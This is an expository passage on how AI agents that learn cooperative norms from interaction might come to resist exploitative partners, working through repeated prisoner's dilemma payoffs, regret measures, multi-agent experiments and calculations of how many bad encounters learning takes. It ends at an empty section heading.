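# The cost and danger of learning to resist exploiters by being exploited

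## Learning norms from interaction, and the problem exploiters pose

In bottom-up norm learning, an AI agent works out the rules of cooperation, including when to punish a partner or walk away, from its dealings with others. An AI agent is software that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal, for example by booking travel, negotiating a lease or trading secondhand goods. The main alternative is top-down norm instillation, where designers supply the norms in advance through fixed rules, a written constitution, or training on behaviour they approve of.

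When an agent learns from others, some of them will cheat. An agent that learns only from experience seems to need experience of cheats before it can handle them, and someone has to bear the losses in the meantime. How serious this problem is depends on how much the agent must lose before it learns, and on whether anything can replace real cheats in its training.

### Rules given and rules learned

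Designers working top-down might give an agent that buys and sells used cameras for its user a short list of rules: never pay before the seller ships, never reveal the most the user would pay, and honour any price once quoted. Under the bottom-up approach, the agent starts with little more than the aim of getting good deals and keeps a record of how each deal turns out. After enough deals, it learns from this record that sellers who want payment outside the platform rarely deliver, and that buyers who get a fair refund tend to come back.

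Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place existing methods on a continuum between these two poles. They note that explicit rules are easy to inspect and regulate, but that designers struggle to define open-ended constraints such as "do no harm", and that rules can contradict one another. The camera agent could quickly run into such a conflict. If it may never pay before the seller ships, and the seller's agent may never ship before the buyer pays, there is no sale. A learning agent can find a compromise that neither set of rules contains, such as paying half now and half on delivery.

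They also count reinforcement learning from human feedback as bottom-up, because people steer the model's training by ranking its outputs and nobody states a principle. For the problem of exploiters, it is more useful to group this training with top-down instillation, because the people doing the ranking approve behaviour in advance and are not trying to take the model's money. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hybrid approach in which agents start with predefined norms and develop them further through interaction. The question about exploiters then applies to whatever the designers leave to interaction.

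An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI agents in democracies argues for learning norms from interaction. Norms depend on what people do and punish, and they keep changing, so it holds that a fixed encoding of them will almost surely fail. It proposes building agents with "normative competence", the ability to detect a social sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust.

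Experiments have tested several ways of learning norms from interaction. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function that classifies an agent's history of behaviour as compliance (0) or violation (1). In its simulated world of orchards and a river that needs cleaning, newcomers infer the local norms by watching others keep and break them. They begin by assuming that nearly everyone follows some shared set of norms, which is sensible in an honest community but less helpful with a partner that keeps the rules until it benefits from breaking them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents built on large language models share a resource that overuse can destroy. They propose norms in plain language, vote on them, and have to infer the consequences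 of their actions from what happens to them.

Agents that learn from interaction can also settle on bad norms. Xu, García and Handfield (2019), in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, simulated agents that decide whether to cooperate by looking at a partner's public reputation. In one version, a central planner imposed a single rule for awarding reputations. In the other, each agent could adopt any of 16 rules and tended to copy whoever earned more. When agents chose their own rules, they reached at most 7% of the cooperation that the best imposed rule produced, and about 3% in populations above 50. These agents were simple imitators, so the figures do not carry over to a modern AI agent, but they show that experience alone does not guarantee cooperative habits.

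### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the research on cheating and cooperation uses one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, an ordinary exchange of goods can have this structure: each side does best by keeping what it has while the other hands something over. For the camera trade, cooperating means paying in full or shipping the camera as described. With the usual numbers the payoffs, buyer first, are:

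| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer earns more by defecting whether the seller cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), and the same is true for the seller. So two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by cooperating. Steady cooperation also earns each player more than taking turns at cheating, which would average 2.5.

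Things change when the same two players meet again and again, because each can now react to what the other did. Four strategies for the repeated game come up constantly. Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and from then on defects for good. Over ten rounds, a player using the strategy on the left earns these totals against each partner:

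| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Against a partner who always defects, always-cooperate scores nothing while the defector scores 50. Tit-for-tat scores 9 against always-defect instead of 10, losing one point because it cooperates in the first round. Punishment also gives a partner a reason to cooperate. A partner who would earn 3 a round by cooperating with grim trigger can defect and earn 5 once, but then earns at most 1 a round. With these payoffs, defecting gains the partner nothing as long as the chance of a further round is always at least one half.

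### Defectors, free-riders and exploiters

"Cheat" covers several kinds of partner that an agent ought to treat differently. A defector is any partner who takes the uncooperative action, for whatever reason. A free-rider is a group member who takes a shared benefit without contributing to it, such as a seller who profits from a marketplace's fraud-reporting scheme but never reports fraud. Free-riders don't need to know anything about the agent and would behave the same way if the agent left the market.

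An exploiter chooses its behaviour to profit from a weakness of the particular agent it is dealing with. Suppose the camera agent always accepts the last offer before its user's deadline. A seller that notices this can stall until the final minute and then name a high price. That seller is an exploiter but not a defector in the ordinary sense, because it ships on time and breaks no promise. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) uses the term "bully" for a similar player, one who insists on an unfair bargain because the other side's algorithm will give in to it.

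An agent's record of a deal that failed through bad luck may look exactly like its record of a theft. For example, a seller might take payment for a camera, lose its stock in a flood, and go bankrupt before refunding anyone. By the definition above, this seller is a defector because the buyer paid and got nothing, but it is neither a free-rider nor an exploiter. Xu, García and Handfield include this sort of accident in their simulations, where an agent that means to cooperate defects by mistake with a probability of 8%.

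Unforgiving strategies do badly after mistakes of this kind. Two grim-trigger players who would otherwise cooperate for ten rounds each finish with 19 points instead of 30 if one delivery fails by accident in round four. Two tit-for-tat players in the same position take turns retaliating and finish with 24 and 29. An agent that learns to treat every default as an attack will therefore lose honest partners, while one that forgives every default lets exploiters pass off theirs as accidents. A single encounter often doesn't show whether a default was an accident or an attack. Better evidence comes from what the partner does next, particularly whether its behaviour shifts when the agent changes its terms.

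### Learning across partners and learning within one interaction

The camera agent learns at two speeds. Over thousands of sales, it can learn a general policy, such as starting with a small order when a seller is new. During a single negotiation, it can also learn what kind of seller it is dealing with. Two late replies and a changed price are reasons to stop, even though the general policy has not changed.

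Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, combined slow learning between games with fast learning within them. Their agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half of an agent's games were against other learning agents, and half were against simple programs defined by five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and a version of grim trigger that looks only one round back are all special cases. The agents were not told whom they faced. Between games, training adjusted the weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine its general policy. Within a game the weights stayed fixed, and the agent could use only the history of moves. Agents that trained against the simple programs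 learned to identify which program they faced and switch to the best reply before the game ended.

An agent can adapt to its current partner without having learned anything from earlier ones. Tit-for-tat does this in a very crude way, using a rule that a person wrote. Learning a general policy requires a supply of different partners, while sizing up a partner requires new rounds with each stranger the agent meets.

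An agent can sometimes do lasting damage by testing how its partner will respond. DiGiovanni and Tewari cite an earlier result that no algorithm can guarantee the best reply to a partner who might be playing either grim trigger or always-cooperate. The two strategies look identical as long as the agent cooperates, so it can only tell them apart by defecting. If the partner is playing grim trigger, that one defection permanently ends the partner's cooperation.

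### Security value, exploitability and regret

Three quantities from game theory make it possible to say how well an agent copes with bad partners.

The security value is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other side does. If u(x, y) is the agent's payoff when it plays x and the partner plays y, then:

security value = max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ]

In the game above, the guaranteed payoff is 1 point a round, and always defecting secures it. Tit-for-tat can fall short of that guarantee by one point over the whole game, however long the game runs.

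Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent can win from a strategy beyond the value of the game. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of adapting to opponents in games with hidden information such as poker, defines it as the opponent's payoff from its best reply minus what the opponent would get in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Writing w for the opponent's payoff and w* for its equilibrium payoff:

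exploitability of x = max over y of w(x, y) − w*

In a game of pure conflict, the agent loses whatever the opponent wins, so safety naturally means zero exploitability. The measure needs more care in trade, where both sides can gain. Suppose the equilibrium is mutual defection, which earns each player 1 a round. Against an agent that always cooperates, a best-responding partner earns 5 a round, 4 above the equilibrium, and the agent earns nothing. Against tit-for-tat, the partner's best long-run reply is to cooperate. The partner then earns 3 a round, 2 above the equilibrium, but the tit-for-tat player also earns 3, so neither has exploited the other.

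Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best strategy in some comparison set would have earned. Over T rounds, with C as the comparison set:

regret = max over s in C of [ total payoff of s over T rounds ] − [ learner's total payoff over T rounds ]

Learning theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The formula doesn't specify how the partner would have behaved had the learner played s. The standard version, external regret, holds the partner's moves fixed. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) show the problem with this in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 points a round each, but always-defect would have earned 5 against the same cooperative moves, so each player has an external regret of 2 points for every round of successful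 cooperation. If both players minimise external regret, their average play converges on mutual defection. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for how the partner would react to the alternative strategy. Against a partner who would have retaliated, the best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains only 2 points in total, a negligible amount over a long game.

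### The argument in four premises

The case that bottom-up learning runs into a dilemma over exploiters rests on four claims.

1. Resistance needs exposure. An agent does not come to resist exploiters unless its learning includes encounters with them, real or simulated.
2. Exposure takes many encounters. The sample cost, meaning the number of encounters and the losses in them that it takes to learn a given resistance, is high.
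3. Gathering the exposure in deployment harms people. The losses fall on users, on firms, or on third parties who never agreed to them.
4. Simulated exposure leaves gaps. Some of the exploitation that people will actually try is missing from the simulation, and the agent stays weak there.

Parts of this argument are already in the literature. Tennant and colleagues list sample inefficiency among the drawbacks of bottom-up methods, since agents learning by trial and error need a great deal of experience even in simple environments. They also say that methods without guarantees are a poor choice for risky uses such as finance. They name simulation as the usual way to meet the need for data but warn, as in the fourth premise, that a simulated social world is very hard to build and may fail to cover or match the real one. Small real cases also illustrate the third premise, such as Project Vend,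 in which Anthropic had an AI model run an office shop and customers talked it into discounts.

If all four premises hold, a designer who relies on bottom-up learning must either let real people take losses while the agent learns or release an agent with weaknesses that no simulation has found. The designer can avoid this choice if any one of the premises is false. If the first is false, an agent could resist exploiters using instructions or general reasoning. If the second is false, a handful of bad deals might be enough. The third would be false if the agent could learn in deployment with only trivial losses, or if everyone who bore them had agreed to. If the fourth is false, simulated exploiters would cover everything that mattered, and training would not require real ones.

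All four are also matters of degree. If a camera-buying agent needs twenty bad deals to learn from, at ten dollars each, it loses two hundred dollars, which its makers could refund. If it needs a hundred thousand, it loses a million dollars, spread across people who only meant to buy a camera.

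## Why an agent that meets only cooperators does not learn to resist defectors

The argument starts from the claim that an agent must encounter defectors to learn to resist them. For the simplest defector, one who defects every round, a calculation by hand is enough to test this claim.

### What cooperative partners leave open

Suppose the camera agent has only ever dealt with sellers who ship what they promised. It pays in full every time, whether it plays always-cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. All three strategies make the same moves and earn the same 3 points a round, so their records are still identical after ten thousand rounds.

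The strategies differ only in situations that never came up. If an agent remembers just the previous round, its strategy after the opening move is a list of four replies:

| Previous round | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
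| Both defected | cooperate | defect | defect |

With a cooperative partner, all three strategies use only the top row. Now take an agent that learns by nudging its strategy in whatever direction raises its reward. Let q be the probability that it cooperates just after a partner has cheated it, and R its expected total reward. If no partner ever cheats, q never comes into play, so changing it changes nothing:

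∂R/∂q = 0

Training therefore does not push q towards retaliation. In a neural network, q may still drift, because the same weights produce replies to many situations, but it could drift towards retaliation or away from it.

Learning by example runs into the same problem. Suppose the agent watches an experienced buyer deal with honest sellers and tries to infer which strategy that buyer follows. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate both predict every observed move with certainty, so by Bayes' rule:

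P(tit-for-tat | moves) / P(always-cooperate | moves) = P(tit-for-tat) / P(always-cooperate)

The agent ends with exactly the odds it started with.

Experimenting doesn't help much, since the agent can only vary its own moves. If it defects on a partner who cooperates unconditionally, it earns 5 instead of 3 and learns to defect. If its partners retaliate, it learns not to defect, but it still hasn't met anyone who would defect unprovoked.

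Honest partners do sometimes default by accident, and here the experience can be worse than useless. The middle column below gives the agent's ten-round total against a tit-for-tat partner that defects once by mistake, in round four:

| Agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Tit-for-tat partner slips once | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 24 | 9 |
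| Grim trigger | 30 | 19 | 9 |

When a cooperative partner defects by mistake, always-cooperate loses 3 points and keeps cooperating. Tit-for-tat starts a cycle of retaliation and ends up with the lower score. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat does better, scoring 9 to always-cooperate's 0. An agent whose partners have only ever defected by mistake has therefore been rewarded for letting defections pass, a habit that a deliberate defector would exploit.

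The missing information therefore has to come from somewhere other than dealings with cooperators, but not necessarily from the agent itself being cheated. A designer might build it in, a language model might have learned it from its training text, or an agent could learn it by observing what happens to others.

### Agents trained among cooperators

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, came close to testing this directly in an early experiment with neural networks. They used a game called Coins, in which two players move around a five-by-five board collecting coins in two colours, one for each player. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

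In one experiment, agents trained in pairs under two reward schemes. When each agent received the sum of both players' points, the pairs learned to collect only coins of their own colour. When each received only its own points, they learned to grab coins of both colours. The trained agents then played 1,000 games in each pairing. Two cooperative agents earned 68 points each on average. When a cooperative agent faced a selfish one, the cooperative agent lost 56 points and the selfish one earned 109. Two selfish agents earned about 2 each, so the cooperative agent would have done about 58 points better against a selfish one if it had also grabbed every coin it could. It never did, because by the end of its training its partners were leaving its coins alone.

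The cooperative agent's reward included its partner's points, so it was not trying to protect its own score. Some of its losses come from that goal and not from having met only cooperators, which makes the result a little harder to interpret.

A technical difficulty in the same work better isolates the effect of missing experience. To judge whether a partner has cheated, an agent must estimate how much the partner gains from each possible move. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that cooperative agents never take each other's coins, so estimates learned from their games may be wrong for that move. They got usable estimates in Coins by adding a second round of training that supplied the missing defections, in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves.

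In more recent experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents that trained against both other learners and simple programs ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers removed the programs and trained each agent against only one other learner, both agents ended up defecting. The same thing happened when the researchers kept the programs but told each agent which program it was facing, which suggests that practice at identifying a partner matters as much as meeting different partners.

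This shows that a narrow set of partners can undermine cooperation as well as resistance. It isn't evidence about agents that meet only cooperators, since two untrained learners often defect on each other. Variety among partners also has a drawback, because agents that adapt to their partner within a game turned out to be vulnerable to extortion by partners that exploit this adaptation.

### Writing reciprocity in

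An agent can resist defectors without having learned to. A person can write tit-for-tat in a line of code, and even in its first game, a constant defector can exploit it for only one round.

That is easy when every move carries the label "cooperate" or "defect". In Coins no single step means "defect", and the main purpose of Lerer and Peysakhovich was to build a version of tit-for-tat that copes without labels. Their agent keeps the cooperative and the selfish policies from training and switches between them according to a rule that the designers wrote:

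1. It starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from the move that policy recommends, the agent simulates the rest of the game twice over, once from the partner's actual move and once from the recommended one.
2. It takes the difference in the partner's average reward as the partner's gain from departing, and adds it to a running total.
3. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for a number of turns, chosen so that the partner loses more than it gained. Then it resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

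In Coins, this agent earned 63 points with a copy of itself, close to the 68 that unconditional cooperators earned together. Against a selfish agent it lost 14 points, while an unconditional cooperator lost 56. A partner earned about 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by being selfish. The researchers then trained a new selfish learner against fixed opponents, and it learned to steal from an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with the reciprocating agent.

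Written reciprocity has also worked in Diplomacy, a much larger game in which seven players bargain before each turn and then move simultaneously, free to break any agreement. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) added a procedure for agreeing on joint moves to agents that already played the version without talking. When deals were binding, these agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate. When agents could agree to a deal and break it on the next move, even simple deal-breakers won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

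People again supplied the remedy, a rule to retaliate against anyone who breaks an agreement. Once most of the players followed it, simple deal-breakers won less often than agents that kept every deal. A deal-breaker that adapted to this population did best by breaking agreements very rarely, though it kept a slight advantage over the agents that retaliated. Kramár and colleagues also found that retaliating against a cheating peer harms the retaliator's own position, so a population of retaliators would not be entirely stable if it kept learning.

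These results refute the strongest form of the premise. An agent can resist a defection without having been cheated, provided a designer can define that defection and the agent can measure it. But these conditions are not always met. The Coins agent needs a simulator of the game, a figure for what each move is worth to the partner, and a designer's decision that cooperation means maximising the two players' total. An agent buying a camera has no formula for what a seller gains by describing a scratched lens as "good". Retaliating for broken agreements would also not deter a seller who stalls until the buyer's deadline, because stalling breaks no agreement.

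The designer must also choose the threshold, which sets how forgiving the rule is. The right threshold depends on how often defaults in that market are accidents rather than attacks, and someone has to learn that from actual defaults.

### What a language model has already read

The agents in Coins began as untrained networks. Before its first camera sale, a language model has already been trained on text about advance-fee fraud, bait-and-switch pricing, fake escrow services and, very likely, tit-for-tat. In the Bayesian formula above, its prior odds may therefore already favour a strategy that retaliates. Honest sellers would then give it no reason to abandon that strategy, even though dealing with them would not have taught it to retaliate.

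*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) provides some evidence on how far this holds. Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, played a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a group fund, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 tokens, but if one keeps its tokens while the others contribute everything, it ends with 22 and they end with 12.

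In the versions where agents rated each other, those that contributed less than their groupmates received worse ratings. Nobody had trained the models on this game, so they could already recognise free-riders and disapprove of them when a prompt asked them to rate contributions. The consequences of poor ratings were mild. They lowered an agent's chance of choosing its next group, and enough of them could exclude it, but fewer than 1% of agents were excluded. Low contributors gave only slightly more in response to this selection, and considerably more when the group talked before contributing.

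To test disruption, the researchers in the same study replaced four of the twelve agents at round 10 or round 20 with newcomers prompted to consider half the current contribution level proper. Contributions fell immediately. Over the next five rounds, the gap between newcomers and established agents nearly disappeared if the newcomers had arrived at round 20, but only narrowed if they had arrived at round 10. This fits the idea that an older norm is harder to dislodge. Groups whose agents could talk to each other recovered best.

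This does not show that the group can resist exploiters. The newcomers had a lower standard but no plan to profit from anyone, and the group recovered partly because they moved towards it, which a real exploiter would have no reason to do. The established agents also had not met only cooperators, since their starting prompts ranged from a strong concern for fairness to a strong preference for their own payoff. Muralidharan and colleagues ran the main tests on GPT-4o-mini and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026, so stronger models may well do better.

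*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* warns that when a test shows agents their rewards directly, language models may simply retrieve a strategy from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. This is another reason for caution about good results in familiar games. Someone studying reasoning would want to rule out retrieval, but for the owner of a camera agent, it is good protection against a scam described in those texts. Success in a textbook dilemma is then only weak evidence that the agent would resist a trick the texts don't describe.

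The premise is therefore much weaker for well-known frauds, because an agent can learn from reading that fake escrow services exist without losing money to one. But text written before an agent existed can't describe that agent's habits, so it can't warn the agent about an exploiter who finds a weakness in them. An agent may also know about a tactic and still fall for it. The model that ran Anthropic's office shop had surely read about haggling, but its customers still talked it into discounts.

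### Learning from what happens to others

People avoid most scams without having fallen for them, largely because they hear about people who did. An agent could learn to avoid exploitation the same way if it saw how other agents dealt with each other or, better still, which behaviour they punished.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents around this idea in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In one of their two games, players eat apples that grow only if the group cleans up pollution. There are two types of pollution, and the group has to concentrate on one, because cleaning both equally produces no apples. Everyone would rather eat than clean. A player takes on the colour of the pollution it last cleaned and turns grey after eating, so free-riders are easy to spot. Players can hit one another with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps,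 and a target hit again soon afterwards loses 10 points.

Each agent trains a small network, called a classifier, to predict whether the group would punish the player in a given scene. The classifier learns from every occasion when any agent could have punished another, labelled by whether it did. Each agent also gets a small built-in reward for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't predict disapproval. Groups of these agents earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

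The researchers then trained each agent's classifier only on sanctions that agent had seen. Averaged over ten runs, the groups still did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with the full public record. This is probably because each agent had far fewer examples, and noisier ones. For the camera agent, this is an argument for sharing reports of bad sellers across the marketplace instead of having each buyer rely on its own acquaintances.

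The agents did well only if the experimenters stopped training the classifier after the first 50 million steps. If it kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause. One explanation they offer is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier stops receiving examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves, so the behaviour returns. Another is that agents kept punishing by accident after most had started to cooperate, and the classifier learned that the group disapproves of cooperators. If the first explanation is right, an agent that has learned to resist defectors can become like one that never met any, because its resistance worked. Designers would then have to keep exposing it to defectors or protect what it learned from later training, as these experimenters did.

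What the agent sees also matters, because the cheat is often the one who comes out ahead. The simulation in *The Role of Social Learning* includes simple agents that imitate successful peers. Agent i copies agent k with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(P_k − P_i)))

where P_k and P_i are their payoffs and δ sets how strongly success attracts imitators. Take always-defect's 50 points and always-cooperate's 0 from their ten-round game, and set δ at 0.1. The victim then copies the cheat with a probability above 99%. An onlooker that has earned nothing itself would do the same. Sanctions change this lesson by cutting the cheat's payoff, which is why the simulation lets agents punish as well as imitate. Copying other agents' sanctions has a weakness of its own, though. In the other game that Vinitsky and colleagues used, some groups came to enforce the planting of a berry that no member preferred,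 because a few chance punishments early on had snowballed into a norm.

It also matters whether an observer can apply what it learns to new kinds of cheating. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish some violations learn a general rule for punishing and apply it to violations they haven't seen. An agent buying camera equipment would need a similar ability for reports of undelivered parcels to make it suspicious of a seller who delivers the wrong lens.

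Second-hand experience weakens the premise that agents learn to resist exploiters by being exploited, but doesn't overturn it. A thousand agents can learn from one buyer's loss without being cheated themselves. However, someone still has to be cheated, and someone has to notice. If a seller quietly profits from how one company's agents behave near deadlines, there are no complaints for other agents to read.

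Agents may be able to get some of the practice without the harm. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put groups of eight agents in a world with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point from each further berry. Agents could punish each other with a beam that took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the agent it hit.

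Without any rule about berries, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous one, because the harm came too long after they ate it. In a second version, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a colour that only the others could see, and anyone who punished a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15. These groups first became good at punishing and only then learned to avoid the poisonous berry. A third version added a taboo on one harmless berry, so that eating it also marked an agent.

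The pointless taboo gave the agents more violations to practise punishing, and they became better enforcers. They spent less time poisoned, and later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though two kinds were now forbidden. Some groups with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no group with both rules did. The gain in the group's total points was temporary, because punishing agents over a harmless berry is wasteful. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stretches and found a statistically significant advantage only in the third and fourth.

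A marketplace could copy this by having its agents enforce a trivial rule about how sellers format their listings. A buyer's agent would regularly practice refusing a deal, filing a report and returning to normal terms once the seller complied, with almost no harm to anyone. But this practice trains only the response to a known violation. In the berry world, the game's rules defined what counted as wrong and violators were marked, so the agents never had to work out that someone had cheated them.

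## How many bad encounters the learning takes

Unlike the agents in the berry world, a camera buyer has to work out for itself who is cheating, and one missing parcel is rarely enough to tell. The second premise is that this kind of learning takes many encounters, but for one seller and one kind of cheating it takes fairly few.

### Telling an exploiter from an unlucky seller

Suppose honest sellers fail to deliver 5% of the time, by accident, and exploiters fail 30% of the time, because they deliver often enough to keep their customers. The agent knows both rates but not which kind of seller it is dealing with. A standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running total. After each dealing, the agent adds the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome was from an exploiter than from an honest seller:

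failure: ln(0.30 / 0.05) = +1.792

delivery: ln(0.70 / 0.95) = −0.305

The agent rejects the seller when the total reaches ln(100), about 4.6, and accepts the seller as honest if it falls to −4.6. With these limits, it makes each kind of mistake about 1% of the time at most. Against an exploiter, the total rises by an average of 0.3 × 1.792 − 0.7 × 0.305 = 0.324 per dealing, so:

dealings needed ≈ ln(100) / 0.324 ≈ 14

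About four of those 14 dealings are betrayals. The true average is two or three dealings higher than 14, because the last failure usually takes the total past the limit. Three failures in a row are enough to reject a seller. Clearing an honest seller takes longer, about 23 dealings, because each delivery is only weak evidence of honesty.

These numbers depend heavily on how much the two kinds of seller differ in their failure rates. If exploiters fail 10% of the time instead of 30%, the agent needs about 223 dealings to identify one and is betrayed about 22 times. An exploiter that betrays the agent less often therefore gets away with more betrayals in total before the agent catches it.

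The number of bad encounters also depends on how common exploiters are. Suppose 100 sellers in a market of 10,000 are exploiters. The test catches about 99 of them, but it may reject up to 99 of the 9,900 honest sellers, so a rejected seller may be about as likely to be honest as not. To be 99% sure that a seller it rejects is an exploiter, the agent needs a likelihood ratio of about 9,800 instead of 100, which takes 28 dealings and eight or nine betrayals.

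The test assumes that a seller's failure rate stays fixed and that the seller stays long enough to be tested. It fails against a thief who takes one large payment and then opens a new account. Limiting how much the agent stakes with any one partner would help more in that case. The test also assumes that the agent already knows both failure rates, which someone must first have learned.

An agent can do that learning before deployment. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained one cooperative and one selfish policy, blended them to create partners with intermediate levels of cooperation, and trained a neural network to judge a partner's level from its moves. During play, the agent only had to recognise that level and respond slightly more cooperatively. This takes few bad encounters in deployment, but the network learned from blends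 of just two policies, and a real exploiter may not resemble either.

### Rare exploiters and many tricks

Besides failing to deliver, sellers can cheat by sending a fake tracking number, swapping the lens for a cheaper one, or stalling until the buyer's deadline. Unless learning to resist one trick helps the agent resist others, it has to encounter each one separately.

Suppose exploiters account for 1% of encounters and use 50 tricks, all equally common. When the agent has met k of them, the chance that the next exploitative encounter shows it a new one is (50 − k)/50, so the average wait is 50/(50 − k) exploitative encounters. Adding up the waits gives:

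50 × (1/50 + 1/49 + ... + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 225

Since only one encounter in a hundred is exploitative, the agent needs about 22,500 encounters in all. Most of the waiting is for the last few tricks:

| Tricks met | Exploitative encounters | All encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 | 3,400 |
| 45 | 111 | 11,100 |
| 49 | 175 | 17,500 |
| 50 | 225 | 22,500 |

This calculation assumes a fixed list of tricks, independent encounters, and an agent that notices every trick and learns to resist it after meeting it once. If the agent has to meet each trick four times, the average rises to about 490 exploitative encounters, or 49,000 encounters in all. If the 50 tricks fall into ten equally common families, and meeting one trick teaches the agent to resist its whole family, the average falls to 29 exploitative encounters, or 2,900 in all. The total here therefore depends more on how well lessons carry over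 to similar tricks than on how many repetitions each lesson takes.

Tricks are unlikely to be equally common, and any inequality means the agent takes longer to meet them all. Suppose the second most common trick turns up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on down to the fiftieth. The ten most common tricks then make up about 65% of all exploitation, so the agent meets the tricks behind most exploitation early. But the rarest trick turns up on average once in 225 exploitative encounters, so waiting for it alone takes as long as meeting all 50 would if they were equally common.

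Missing a trick that comes up only once in 22,500 encounters can still be harmful, because exploiters choose which tricks to use. Once agents resist the common ones, exploiters have good reason to switch to a rare one that still works. They can also invent new tricks. If they do, no number of encounters will cover them all, and estimating how much remains unseen is a separate problem.

A single user who buys ten cameras a year would need 2,250 years to reach 22,500 encounters. A marketplace that pools its agents' experience might reach that number in a week, and only about 225 of the encounters would involve an exploiter. At ten dollars each, those bad deals would cost $2,250. Under these assumptions, the premise holds for an agent learning alone but is much weaker for a large company whose agents share what they learn.

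### Learning an opponent's habits in a short match

In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) measured how fast a program can learn a stranger's habits in Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and a player may bet one more chip. If the second player avoids obviously bad moves, two numbers describe their whole strategy, namely how often they bluff with the lowest card and how often they call a bet with the middle one.

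The learner played first, a position that loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both sides play their equilibrium strategies. It could come out ahead only by finding and exploiting its opponent's mistakes, so in this experiment the learner was the exploiter. It faced six opponents, each with a fixed, flawed strategy that called for a different best reply.

Against one of these opponents, a learner that estimated the two numbers directly took about 200 hands to get close to the highest possible winnings. Most of the others took several hundred. A second learner chose among seven ready-made strategies according to how much each had won, using an algorithm designed to prevent a deceptive opponent from trapping it. It still hadn't reached the maximum after 900 hands.

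Doing better than the equilibrium strategy was much easier. A learner that studied its opponent for 50 hands and then played the best reply to the strategy it had inferred usually did better than the equilibrium player, and 50 hands was a reasonable point to stop studying in matches of various lengths up to 400 hands. Hoehn and colleagues also found that learners did worse when they treated their starting guess as if it rested on 20 observed decisions rather than two, and that those that held a wrong guess firmly did worst.

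In Kuhn poker, the first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all with the same guaranteed result. Those with more frequent betting revealed more about the opponent and led to higher winnings later. An agent may therefore be able to pick the most informative of several equally safe ways to deal with a stranger.

The conditions were favourable because the learner knew the rules and payoffs, and its opponents never changed how they played. A strategy for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, which people actually play, has around a billion billion parameters instead of two. In a negotiation over a camera, the learner wouldn't even have a list of possible moves.

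### When a test costs the partnership

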